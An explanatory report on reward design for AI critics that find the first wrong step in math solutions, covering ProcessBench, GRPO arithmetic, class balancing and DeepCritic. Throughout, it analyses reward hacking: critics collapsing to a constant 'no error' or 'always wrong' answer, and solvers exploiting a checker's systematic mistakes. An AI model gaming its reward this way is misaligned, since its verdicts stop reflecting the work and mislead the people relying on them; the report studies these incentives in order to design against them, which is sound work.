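# Reinforcement learning rewards for critics that identify the erroneous step

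## The task and how a critic is trained by reward

Language models solve mathematical problems by writing out solutions in steps, some of which are wrong. A critic is a language model that reads the problem and the finished solution and reports which step contains the first error, or that there is none. Developers use these reports to choose among candidate solutions, to send a solution back for repair, or to train the model that wrote it. Prompting alone can turn a general-purpose model into a rough critic, but several groups have trained critics by reinforcement learning. The critic writes many critiques, a rule assigns each one a numerical reward, and training makes the high-scoring critiques more likely. The choice of rule matters because some rules reward a critic that ignores the solution and always answers "no error".

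In this report, "critic" always means the model that judges a written solution. An older use of the word in reinforcement learning refers to a network that estimates how much reward to expect during training.

### A worked example

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, a benchmark for this task, give the following case. The problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produced five steps, which the benchmark numbers from 0:

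- Step 0: cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- Step 4: hence n = 28.

Step 2 is wrong. The true identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, and the right answer is 152, since cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°).

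The critic has to output a written critique and a first-error index, which is 2 here. For a clean solution, one with no wrong steps, the index is −1. When Zheng and colleagues gave this case to QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger reasoning model, it accepted steps 0 and 1, tested the identity in step 2 at θ = 30°, got √3/2 on one side and −√3/2 on the other, and answered 2.

A program can compare the critic's step index with a label, but grading the written critique would take another judge. The simplest reward, called exact match, is therefore 1 if the index matches the label and 0 otherwise. A looser reward checks only the critic's verdict on whether the whole solution is correct. A critic can report an error in a correct solution, miss the error in a wrong one, or recognize that a solution is wrong but name the wrong step. Reward designers disagree most about how to score the third case.

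### Why the first error is the target

Step 3 of the cosine solution is true on its own, and step 4 follows from it. Whether to label either one "wrong" is a matter of taste. Zheng and colleagues make the same point with an example in which a mistake gives x = 2 instead of x = 3. The algebra after the mistake may be valid but still use a false value. They therefore ask for the earliest error. Every step before it is correct, so annotators know what to look for.

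*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which trains a small student model with the help of a larger teacher, classifies errors more finely. The teacher lists errors in the student's solutions, and a judge model with access to the reference answer sorts each listed error into one of four classes. A new error would be wrong even if every earlier step were right. A propagated error is valid reasoning that goes wrong only because it uses the result of an earlier mistake. A restatement repeats an earlier wrong result with no new reasoning, and the last class is for steps that contain no error. By these definitions, step 2 above is a new error. The conclusion n = 28 is a propagated error, or perhaps a restatement, since the line does little more than state the result.

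The same paper measured how strongly errors carry forward. It took 85 wrong student solutions to problems that the teacher solves from scratch at least half the time, cut them off at increasing depths, and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's success rate fell from 82% with none of the student's text to 29% at the deepest cut, while the share of continuations ending in the student's own wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. Yet when the teacher had to list the errors in these same fragments, the judge accepted between 73% and 81% of its flags, and this rate had little relation to whether the teacher could continue correctly. That is encouraging for the idea of a critic, but the percentages count propagated errors and restatements as valid flags, so they do not show how often the teacher would have named the first error. For example, a critic that answers "step 4" for the cosine solution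 has flagged a false statement but gets a reward of 0 under exact match.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object to using the first error as the unit because later steps can repair an earlier mistake. They model each step with one probability of breaking the argument and another of repairing it. Their objection is strongest for long reasoning traces in which a model backtracks, and weaker for short finished write-ups like the one above, where no step after step 2 revisits the false identity.

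### Where the labels come from

Step labels come from three sources. Human annotators read solutions and mark the steps. Monte Carlo estimation samples many continuations from a step and uses the share that reach the correct final answer as a sign of whether the step is sound. The third source is another model, which either writes a verdict or, as in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026), assigns probabilities to a "correct" or "incorrect" mark after each step.

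The best-known human-labelled dataset is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built for *Let's Verify Step by Step* from model-written solutions to competition-style problems. After filtering, it holds about 800,000 step labels over 75,000 solutions. Labellers were admitted only if they agreed with the researchers' reference labels at least 75% of the time in a screening test. As Gan and colleagues note, annotation stops at the first error, so the dataset gives the index of that error directly but no labels for later steps. The great majority of labels from the main collection phase belong to incorrect solutions, so the mix of clean and erroneous solutions is lopsided unless the trainer corrects it.

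Human labels have so far generalised better than Monte Carlo ones, though the comparison is loose. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on the human-labelled PRM800K to score each step, and it averaged 56.5 on their benchmark. Math-Shepherd, a 7B model trained on Monte Carlo labels, scored 31.5, but it also started from a different base model. Gadetsky and colleagues' approach uses no labels and scored between 39.8 and 58.3 on the benchmark's four subsets. They had to add a correction to their scoring method because the score could rise spuriously when every solution in a batch received the same error position.

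Step labels depend on what the labeller counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. During one training run with the Lean labels, the number of times the critic flagged a step earlier than the one ProcessBench labels rose from 158 to 236 to 379. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its gap on the benchmark to this difference in convention, but has not tested the explanation directly. Formal checking can also produce wrong labels. In one of the paper's examples, a mathematically sound step is labelled "incorrect" because its Lean translation names a library theorem in a form the program rejects.

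### One training update

Most of the critics in later sections learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. One update on the cosine solution runs as follows. The critic reads the solution and writes a group of critiques, say eight, with some randomness so that they differ. A program extracts the index from each and assigns the reward. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far that critique lies above or below its group. In the notation of *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), with the group size written as G:

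$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

Here r is the reward, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose two of the eight critiques name step 2, three answer "no error", and the other three name steps 1, 3 and 4. Under the exact-match reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

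| Index given | Critiques | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| −1 ("no error") | 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 1, 3 or 4 | 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two critiques with positive advantage and lowers it for those in the other six. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the model. Every token in a critique has the same advantage, so a critique that reaches 2 through muddled reasoning is reinforced as much as one that tests the identity properly.

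Some software divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which would change +1.73 to +1.62. *OR Else* (2026) warns that the convention affects the estimate, and its version of the formula adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

Rewarding a right answer with 10 instead of 1 changes nothing, because the division in the formula removes the scale. Only differences in reward between critiques of the same solution matter. If all eight critiques earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that solution, as Gan and colleagues point out for groups in which every answer is wrong. This is a practical concern early in training, when a weak critic may fail to find a hard error in any of its eight attempts.

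*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trained a model to judge the steps of software agents. On failed runs, its step reward multiplied a score for leaving correct steps alone by a score for catching wrong ones. A critic that labels every step the same way earns 0 under this reward, but so does any critic that has not yet caught a real mistake. The paper therefore gave the step score a weight of 0.7 and added 0.3 for a correct overall verdict, which a critic can learn to give before it can locate mistakes. Almost every design that gives partial credit like this raises the question of whether critics can use it to earn reward for lazy answers.

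Dividing by σ also produces larger advantages on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong than on questions in between, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a bias of GRPO. If one critique in eight is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If seven are right, the wrong one gets −2.65.

### ProcessBench and its F1

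The cosine example comes from the standard benchmark for critics, which contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. The problems come from four sources and range in difficulty from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH).

| Subset | Erroneous | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 |
| MATH | 594 | 406 |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 |

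Zheng and colleagues drew equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. The table is imbalanced because some solutions with a right answer contained a wrong step. The share was 3.5% in GSM8K and 51.8% in Omni-MATH, so the final answer is a poor substitute for a step label on hard problems. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more read it if the first three disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. The first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions, so some of the remaining labels are probably wrong, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

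For each subset the benchmark computes two accuracies. The first, $a_e$, is the share of erroneous solutions for which the critic names the exact step. The second, $a_c$, is the share of clean solutions for which it answers "no error". The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

A critic that always answers "no error" has $a_c = 1$ and $a_e = 0$, so its F1 is 0. A critic that always names the same step has $a_c = 0$, so its F1 is also 0. An ordinary average of the two accuracies would give the first critic 50%. Real models come close to both extremes. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct was right on 98.3% of the clean solutions and 0.9% of the erroneous ones, for an F1 of 1.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged nearly every solution as erroneous. It was right on 0.8% of the clean solutions and 32.0% of the erroneous ones, for an F1 of 1.6.

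The protection is incomplete. Errors cluster in the early steps, so a critic that guesses with equal probability between "no error" and one common early step will score above zero. If a quarter of the errors were at that step, the critic's accuracy would be 50% on correct solutions and 12.5% on erroneous ones, for an F1 of 20. Low scores on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a critic reads the solution.

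Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report in *GPRM* an average F1 of 75.8 for their 14B model, which they trained with GRPO. The highest score in their table is 87.9, for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and matches the figure Zheng and colleagues had published. The table includes no frontier models from 2026, so 87.9 may not be the best current score. The 14B model does better on error-free solutions than on erroneous ones in all four subsets. The gap is widest on GSM8K, at 93.4% against 62.3%, so most of the room for improvement there is in finding errors.

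*Reasoning Jury* (2026) evaluates newer models on a different step-level test, where GPT-5.4 reached a balanced F1 of 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 73.7. These scores should not be ranked with ProcessBench scores because the metric and data differ and each score is based on roughly 200 records. Opus 4.6's flags were correct 81.7% of the time, but it caught only 62.5% of the real defects.

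## What a critic earns by giving the same answer every time

A critic can earn reward without reading the solution by always giving the answer that is most often right. How much reward it earns depends on the reward rule and on the share of error-free solutions in the training data, and both effects can be calculated by hand. The dataset used here is invented, so the results show the direction of the incentives rather than how any real critic would behave.

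### Where first errors fall

Take solutions of five steps, numbered 1 to 5, in which each step has a 20% chance of being wrong if all the steps before it are right. Step 1 then holds the first error in 20% of solutions. Step 2 can hold it only if step 1 is right, so its share is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. With an error rate p and L steps, the general formulas are:

$$P(\text{first error at step } k) = p(1-p)^{k-1}, \qquad P(\text{clean}) = (1-p)^L$$

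| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of solutions | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.102 | 0.082 | 0.328 |

Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* that error labels follow a geometric distribution whenever annotation stops at the first error and every step has the same error rate. Early steps are then labelled most often, even though they are no harder than late ones.

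Real error rates vary from step to step. An opening step that only restates the problem is rarely wrong, so the most common label may be step 2 or 3. The argument depends only on q, the share of erroneous solutions whose first error is at the most common step, whichever step that is. In the example, q is 0.200/0.672, or about 0.30.

### Payoffs under the two rewards

Under the exact-match reward, a critic that always answers "no error" earns 1 on every clean solution, for an average of 0.328. Always answering "step 1" earns an average of 0.200, and always answering "wrong" without naming a step earns nothing because it never matches a label. The verdict reward ignores the location, so "step 1" and "wrong" both earn 0.672 under it, about twice as much as "no error".

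Suppose the trainer now balances the data so that half the solutions are clean, and leaves the pattern of errors among the rest unchanged.

| Constant answer | Exact match, 33% clean | Verdict, 33% clean | Exact match, 50% clean | Verdict, 50% clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No error" | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| "Step 1" | 0.200 | 0.672 | 0.149 | 0.500 |
| "Wrong" | 0 | 0.672 | 0 | 0.500 |

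Balancing clean and erroneous solutions works as intended under the verdict reward. Every constant answer earns 0.500, and a critic can do better only by telling good solutions from bad ones. Under exact match, balancing makes the problem worse. Always answering "no error" rises from 0.328 to 0.500 while always answering "step 1" falls to 0.149, so the advantage of never flagging an error grows from 0.13 to 0.35. This happens because clean solutions all share one label, while erroneous ones are spread over five.

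The two extreme models from the ProcessBench results show how the share of clean solutions affects reward. On the Omni-MATH subset, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct almost never located an error, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged nearly every solution. About 24% of that subset is clean, and at that mix both models would earn an average exact-match reward of 0.24. On half-clean data, the same behavior would earn Qwen2.5-Coder 0.50 and Llama 0.16.

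Unbalanced data can be just as harmful under the verdict reward. Ye and colleagues' test set, drawn from PRM800K, has 1,152 steps, 129 of them wrong, and averages 7.7 steps per solution, which makes about 150 solutions. If each wrong step ends a solution, 86% of the solutions are erroneous, and a critic that rejects everything would earn 0.86 under the verdict reward. A critic in the Mirror-Critique project did learn to reject everything. On Ye and colleagues' set, exact match gives a critic much less incentive to repeat one answer. Always answering "no error" would earn 0.14, and always answering "step 1" would earn about 0.11 if the error rate is the same at every step.

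### The break-even class mix

Let c be the share of clean solutions. Under exact match, "no error" earns c, and naming the commonest step earns (1 − c)q. The two are equal when

$$c = (1-c)\,q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

When q is 0.30, the best constant strategy is to never flag an error if more than 23% of solutions are clean, and to always name step 1 if less than 23% are.

Under the verdict reward, the break-even share is 50% whatever q is. The break-even shares for the two rewards would match only if every error fell on the same step. Otherwise, no class mix can make the constant answers earn equal amounts under both rewards. For example, when 23% of the solutions are clean, a critic that always answers "wrong" earns 0.77 under the verdict reward.

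The break-even share is lower when errors are more spread out, as they tend to be in long solutions. But if trainers don't adjust the mix, the share of clean solutions also falls as length grows. At a 20% per-step error rate, 21% of seven-step solutions and 17% of eight-step solutions are clean, while step 1 holds the first error in 20% of both. The best constant answer under exact match therefore switches from "no error" to "step 1" at eight steps. A dataset that mixes short and long solutions may contain both incentives, and a critic could exploit them by choosing its answer from the length alone.

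At the break-even mix of 23%, both constant answers earn 0.23, and a weak critic that reads the solution carefully may earn less than that at first. Choosing this mix removes the preference for one constant answer over the other, but it does not by itself ensure that reading the solution earns more than giving a constant answer.

### A critic that has read the solution but is unsure

The same incentive also affects critics that read the solution. Suppose a critic reads a three-step solution and correctly estimates a 0.30 chance that it has no errors, and chances of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25 that the first error is at steps 1, 2 and 3.

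| Answer | Chance it is exactly right | Chance the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| "No error" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Step 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Step 2 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Step 3 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

An error is 70% likely, but that probability is split among three steps, each less likely than "no error" at 30%. The best answer under exact match is the single most probable label, so even a careful, well-calibrated critic would answer "no error" here.

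When a critic suspects m steps equally, flagging one of them has a higher expected reward than reporting no error only if the chance of an error exceeds m/(m + 1). That threshold is 50% for one suspect step, 75% for three and 83% for five. A critic trained to maximise this reward should therefore miss more errors in long solutions, where it has more steps to suspect, even if it remains just as good at detecting that a solution contains an error.

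Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, write that a plain 0-or-1 reward leads a critic to answer "correct" too often, because full reward is easier to get on correct solutions. They reward the verdict and the step separately, and other designs give less reward the further the named step is from the true one. The verdict reward avoids the problem in this case because it gives 0.70 for flagging an error. But it gives the same reward for all three steps, so the critic has no reason to look for the right one.

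### Groups that teach nothing

Average reward is not all that matters under GRPO, since a solution teaches nothing when all its critiques earn the same reward. For a critic that earns the reward with probability p on each of G attempts, this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If a critic has a 5% chance of naming the exact step on each attempt, the probability that eight attempts all succeed or all fail is about 0.95⁸, or 66%, since eight successes in a row are practically impossible. The probability falls to 44% with sixteen attempts and 19% with thirty-two.

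Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these groups silent and estimated how common they are on real problems. They used Big-Math, whose 215,608 problems Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would give a silent group, and at 64, 17% still would. Most of that 17% would give a silent group again after another 64 attempts, because the model had solved 4.0% of all the problems in none of its attempts and 7.2% in every attempt. These estimates are based on success rates for solving problems, and the rates for finding the first error may well be lower.

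Bay and Yearick also work out how much a group teaches when it is not silent. If k of the G answers earn the reward, the update has the form

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where the bracket is the difference between the average direction that makes the successful answers more likely and the average direction for the failures. The factor σ, the standard deviation of the rewards as before, is 0.50 when eight critiques split evenly and 0.33 when only one succeeds.

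Even when the data is balanced, most of the training signal can reinforce "no error". A critic early in training might give that answer on 70% of its attempts at clean solutions and find the exact step on 5% of its attempts at erroneous ones. Only 6% of the clean groups would then provide no training signal, compared with 66% of the erroneous ones. Clean solutions would make up half the dataset but 74% of the groups that provide any signal. Averaged over all groups, σ would be 0.41 for clean solutions and 0.12 for erroneous ones.

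A silent group of failures also does nothing to discourage wrong answers. Suppose that, in eight critiques of an erroneous solution, five answer "no error" and three flag a step other than the erroneous one. Exact match gives all eight zero, whereas the verdict reward would give the three flags positive advantages and the five "no error" answers negative ones. Under the verdict reward, a critic that flags erroneous solutions half the time would produce a silent group of eight less than 1% of the time.

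One common remedy is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards silent groups and samples new ones until the batch is full. This avoids wasted updates, but in the example above, clean solutions would make up 74% of the batch. A trainer who wants a particular class mix has to restore it after discarding the silent groups.

Silent groups, in which every answer earns the same reward, matter most when a critic has collapsed to a single answer. If it always answers "no error", every clean group earns all ones and every erroneous group earns all zeros. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward cannot move the critic away from that answer. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a mathematical model of GRPO, where an answer that starts with zero probability can never gain any. A real critic usually retains a small chance of giving another answer, but at a group size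 of eight it may take many groups before one appears.

### GRPO and the break-even point

GRPO's rescaling of each group does not move the break-even mix, at least in the simplest case, where the critic ignores the solution and answers "no error" with probability m and "step 1" otherwise. This critic succeeds with probability m on a clean solution and 1 − m on a solution whose first error is at step 1. After rescaling, a group of eight with three successes has as large an effect as one with five, so the average updates from these two kinds of solution are equally strong and push m in opposite directions. On all other erroneous solutions, every answer fails, so the group produces no update.

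As before, this leaves only the fractions of solutions to compare, c for "no error" and (1 − c)q for "step 1". When half the solutions are clean, 50% push the critic towards "no error", 15% push it towards "step 1", and the other 35% do not push it at all.

### Why class weights cancel

The obvious way to correct an imbalance is to pay more for the neglected class, for instance 3 points instead of 1 for finding the step in an erroneous solution. Under GRPO this has no effect, just as a reward of 10 works no better than a reward of 1, because the weight is the same for every critique in the group. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives a short proof that also covers adding a constant. If each reward r becomes ar + b, with a positive, then

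$$\frac{(ar_i+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

This example again uses the group of eight in which two critiques name the right step. The last column shows Dr. GRPO, a version without the division that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, discussed below, proposed.

| Critique | Reward | GRPO advantage | Dr. GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right step, weight 1 | 1 | +1.73 | +0.75 |
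| Any other answer, weight 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| Right step, weight 3 | 3 | +1.73 | +2.25 |
| Any other answer, weight 3 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.75 |

A penalty for false alarms also cancels out. A trainer might score a false alarm on a clean solution −1 instead of 0, with a correct "no error" still worth 1. This doubles each reward and subtracts 1 (a = 2 and b = −1), so the advantages stay the same. Whenever a group contains only two reward values, the advantages depend only on how many critiques received the higher one. The size of a third value, such as partial credit for a right verdict with a wrong step, does affect the advantages, because the division preserves the relative size of the gaps between rewards. Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which prevents exact cancellation but normally has a negligible effect.

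Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *ViRA* while training models to answer questions about very large photographs. Their method multiplies all the advantages for one image by a common weight. They point out that dividing each group's advantages by their own scale would cancel this weight, so they divide by a single scale computed over the whole batch.

However, they kept a separate mean for each image, and critic trainers have reason to do the same. In a comparison on several versions of the same photograph, pooling both the mean and the standard deviation across versions gave 52.6% accuracy on complete sets, compared with 59.3% when GRPO treated each version separately. With a pooled mean, a guess that suits one version earns credit for scoring above the set's average. A critic that always answers "no error" would get the same undeserved credit on clean solutions.

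A class weight can still take effect by three routes:

- **Sampling.** The trainer changes how many solutions of each class the critic sees. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, train one model both to solve problems and to check answers, and use equal numbers of checks on answers labelled right and wrong. Their reward depends only on the verdict, for which an even split is the neutral mix. An exact-match trainer with q at 0.30 would need 23% clean solutions instead.
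- **The loss.** The weight comes in after the division by σ. Tian and colleagues average the loss over clean and erroneous solutions separately and then average the two results, leaving out terms equal to zero. *LaSeR* (2025), which trains a model to score its own solutions, also weights its loss by class. Its training curves show less bias towards the larger class, with reasoning accuracy still high.
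- **The advantage formula.** The trainer drops the division or applies one scale to the whole batch, as Lin and colleagues do.

Leaving the zero terms out of the average, as Tian and colleagues do, can also remove the pull towards "no error". In the earlier case of a critic that answers only "no error" or "step 1", it excludes the 35% of solutions that give silent groups, and the remaining erroneous solutions then count for as much as the clean ones. This result is specific to that simple critic, but it suggests that weighting the loss can correct an imbalance that equal sampling leaves in place.

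### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, dropped the division for a different reason, the bias towards very easy and very hard questions described earlier. Their version, Dr. GRPO, also removes division by answer length, which had penalised long wrong answers less per token than short ones. In their experiments on mathematical problems, Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers shorter without reducing reasoning performance.

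The main attraction for a critic is that class weights work. On half-clean data with q at 0.30, weighting erroneous solutions by 1/q, about 3.4, would make always answering "no error" and always answering "step 1" earn the same average reward under exact match. The unsure critic described earlier would also change its answer, since a 25% chance of a reward of 3.4 is worth more than a 30% chance of 1. It would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

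The drawback is that hard solutions count for less. Without the division, the strength of the update is σ² rather than σ. A group with one success in eight then produces an update 44% as strong as that of an evenly split group, compared with 66% under GRPO. Bay and Yearick simulated both methods with 6,000 artificial problems, each represented by a single success probability. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter had reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Learning on one simulated problem could not improve performance on another, so the gap may be different for a language model. Still, erroneous solutions are usually the hard ones for a critic, so part of any class weight would go towards offsetting this loss.

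### What a constant critic is worth

Rad and colleagues measure the quality of a checker with a quantity known as Youden's index:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that the critic approves, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong solutions that it approves. A critic that never flags an error approves every solution, so J = TPR − FPR = 1 − 1 = 0. A critic that always names step 1 approves none, so J is again 0. J is also 0 for a critic that approves solutions at random at any fixed rate.

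A critic that always gives the same answer cannot help choose between candidate solutions, because its approval doesn't indicate which are right. It cannot train a solver either. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that a solver improves when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. Their experiments with artificially corrupted rewards on Python programming tasks showed the same boundary.

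Checkers with the same J can differ in how well they train a solver. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that in those experiments, with J at 0.3, the solver scored 16.0 when most of the checker's mistakes were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were approvals of wrong ones. With clean rewards, it scored 20.8. Missed errors may therefore do more damage than false alarms when a critic trains a solver. The survey also warns that a solver can learn to trigger a checker's systematic mistakes, which random corruption does not test.

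On half-clean data, the average verdict reward is exactly (1 + J)/2, so a critic can raise it only by becoming a better checker. With exact match, a better checker can earn less. Suppose a critic approves 70% of clean solutions, flags 60% of erroneous ones and names the right step in a third of those flags. Its J is 0.3 and its average verdict reward is 0.65, but its average exact-match reward is 0.45, less than the 0.50 it would earn by answering "no error" every time.

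## DeepCritic: reward only for the exact step

*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose open model. The model first learned to imitate about 4,500 long critiques. It then trained with GRPO on labelled solutions, receiving a reward of 1 for the correct first-error index and 0 for any other answer. Under this exact-match reward, a critic that always answers "no error" would average 0.50 on data where half the solutions have no errors.

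### Stage one: critiques written in three passes

Existing models' critiques tend to repeat the solution's reasoning and then agree with it. On a test set drawn from PRM800K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified the exact step with the error in only 15.2% of erroneous solutions. DeepCritic's first stage teaches the model to check each step twice, using different methods, before judging it.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the training critiques for a small set of human-labelled PRM800K solutions:

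1. **First critique.** The model reads the problem and the whole solution but judges one step only, as right or wrong. It does this for every step up to the first one labelled wrong.
2. **Critique of the critique.** The model checks the same step by another method or looks for a flaw in the first critique. It makes sixteen attempts, and the researchers pick one at random from those that agree with the human label.
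3. **Merger.** The model combines the two texts into one, with added phrases of hesitation and reflection, so that the result reads as a single train of thought.

Yang and colleagues kept a solution only if the second pass matched the human label at every step. They then joined the step critiques and added the index of the first error at the end.

The resulting data contains 27,806 step critiques, of which 4,100 concern steps labelled wrong. Each full critique stops at the first error, so it contains at most one such step. About 91% of the 4,500 full critiques therefore end by flagging an error, which leaves the model few examples of approving a whole solution.

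The first pass misjudged 14% of the wrong steps and 3% of the right ones. In these 1,303 cases the merged text shows a critic correcting itself, a skill Yang and colleagues wanted the small model to learn. The larger model's real error rate was probably higher, because the filter had already removed the solutions on which the model's judgement never matched the label.

### Stage two: the reward and the training run

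The critic writes eight critiques of each solution, and each batch contains 128 solutions. Many reinforcement learning set-ups include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Yang and colleagues set this penalty to zero, so it would not have slowed the critic if it had begun to give the same answer for every solution.

DeepCritic also capped each critique at 8,192 tokens and selected solutions by number of steps so that few critiques would hit the cap. Without this selection, the cap could have encouraged the critic to flag early steps. The critic has to discuss every step to approve a solution, but its critique ends early if it flags step 2. A critique cut off by the cap gives no index and earns nothing, so a tight cap would penalise "no error" more often than an early flag.

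The reward doesn't depend on the argument that leads to the index, and the paper's opening example shows why that matters. The problem is to find the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution calls the first integer x, sets 4x + 12 = y², and claims in step 2 that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The trained critic rejects step 2, arguing that y only has to be even.

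The claim in step 2 is true, however. Since x is even, y²/4 = x + 3 is odd, so y is twice an odd number, and y − 2 and y + 2 are both multiples of 4. In the smallest case, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, so y is 6, y − 2 is 4 and y + 2 is 8. A strict marker might still reject the step for giving no proof, but the critic's objection is false. The critique still earns full reward if the label is step 2.

The paper's longer case study has a similar flaw. The critic accepts a step claiming that 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁺¹ leaves the same remainder as 2ⁿ⁺² when divided by 5, and it places the first error one step later. The claim is false for n = 0, where the remainders are 2 and 4. Two examples cannot show how common bad arguments are, but the authors chose both to illustrate careful critique.

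### Automatic labels for the first error

Yang and colleagues ran stage two separately on two datasets. One has 40,700 items with human labels from PRM800K. The other has 14,200 items labeled by Monte Carlo estimation, for cases where human annotation is too expensive.

For the automatic set, they took grade-school, competition and olympiad problems from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection, and had three small Qwen2.5 models write several solutions to each. They dropped any problem on which all the solutions were right or all were wrong. They then cut each solution with a wrong final answer after every step and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct continue from each cut N times. Let s_j be the share of continuations from the end of step j that reach the correct answer. Step k counts as the first error if

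$$s_j > \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ for all } j < k \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_j = 0 \ \text{ for all } j \ge k$$

DeepCritic discards a solution if no step meets both conditions. A solution with a correct final answer can still contain a wrong step, so DeepCritic labels it −1 only if more than half the continuations from every intermediate step succeed.

The invented cases below all have a wrong final answer and use eight continuations per cut. The numbers are successes out of eight.

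| Solution | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | First error at step 3 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Discarded |
| C | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Discarded |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | First error at step 1 |

The rule keeps only solutions with a sharp drop from mostly succeeding to always failing. That removes many doubtful cases, but the labels still depend on what a 7B model can finish. Suppose step 3 is valid but leads into a hard calculation that the model completes 10% of the time, and the real error is at step 4. There is a 43% chance that all eight continuations from step 3 fail, in which case the rule marks step 3 as the error. If any succeed, the success rate is almost certainly still below half, so the solution is discarded. The chance that the rule correctly marks step 4 is less than one in a thousand, so almost every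 solution of this kind that survives the filter is mislabelled.

The opposite mistake happens when more than half the continuations recover from a wrong step. The rule then labels that step correct and either marks a later step as the error or discards the solution.

Solution D shows a third problem. Step 1 has no earlier steps to test, so the first condition does not apply. If a problem is so hard that the model always fails, even from a valid first step, the rule marks that step as the error. Dropping problems with no correct sampled solution removes the worst of these cases, but problems that the models solve only occasionally can remain.

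Under exact match, a critic that correctly names step 4 earns 0 when the label is wrongly step 3. A verdict reward would be unaffected. *RefCritic* (2025) trains without step labels by combining a verdict reward with a second reward meant to reflect how well the critique helps a solver refine its answer.

### Average scores

Yang and colleagues tested the critics on the four ProcessBench subsets, the PRM800K test set and MR-GSM8K, which contains labelled solutions to grade-school problems. The first column of scores averages F1 over all six sets, and the second covers only ProcessBench, for comparison with other critics.

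| Critic | Six sets | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 34.1 | 32.7 |
| After stage one | 54.1 | 52.4 |
| After RL on 14,200 automatic labels | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| After RL on 40,700 human labels | 67.1 | 66.3 |

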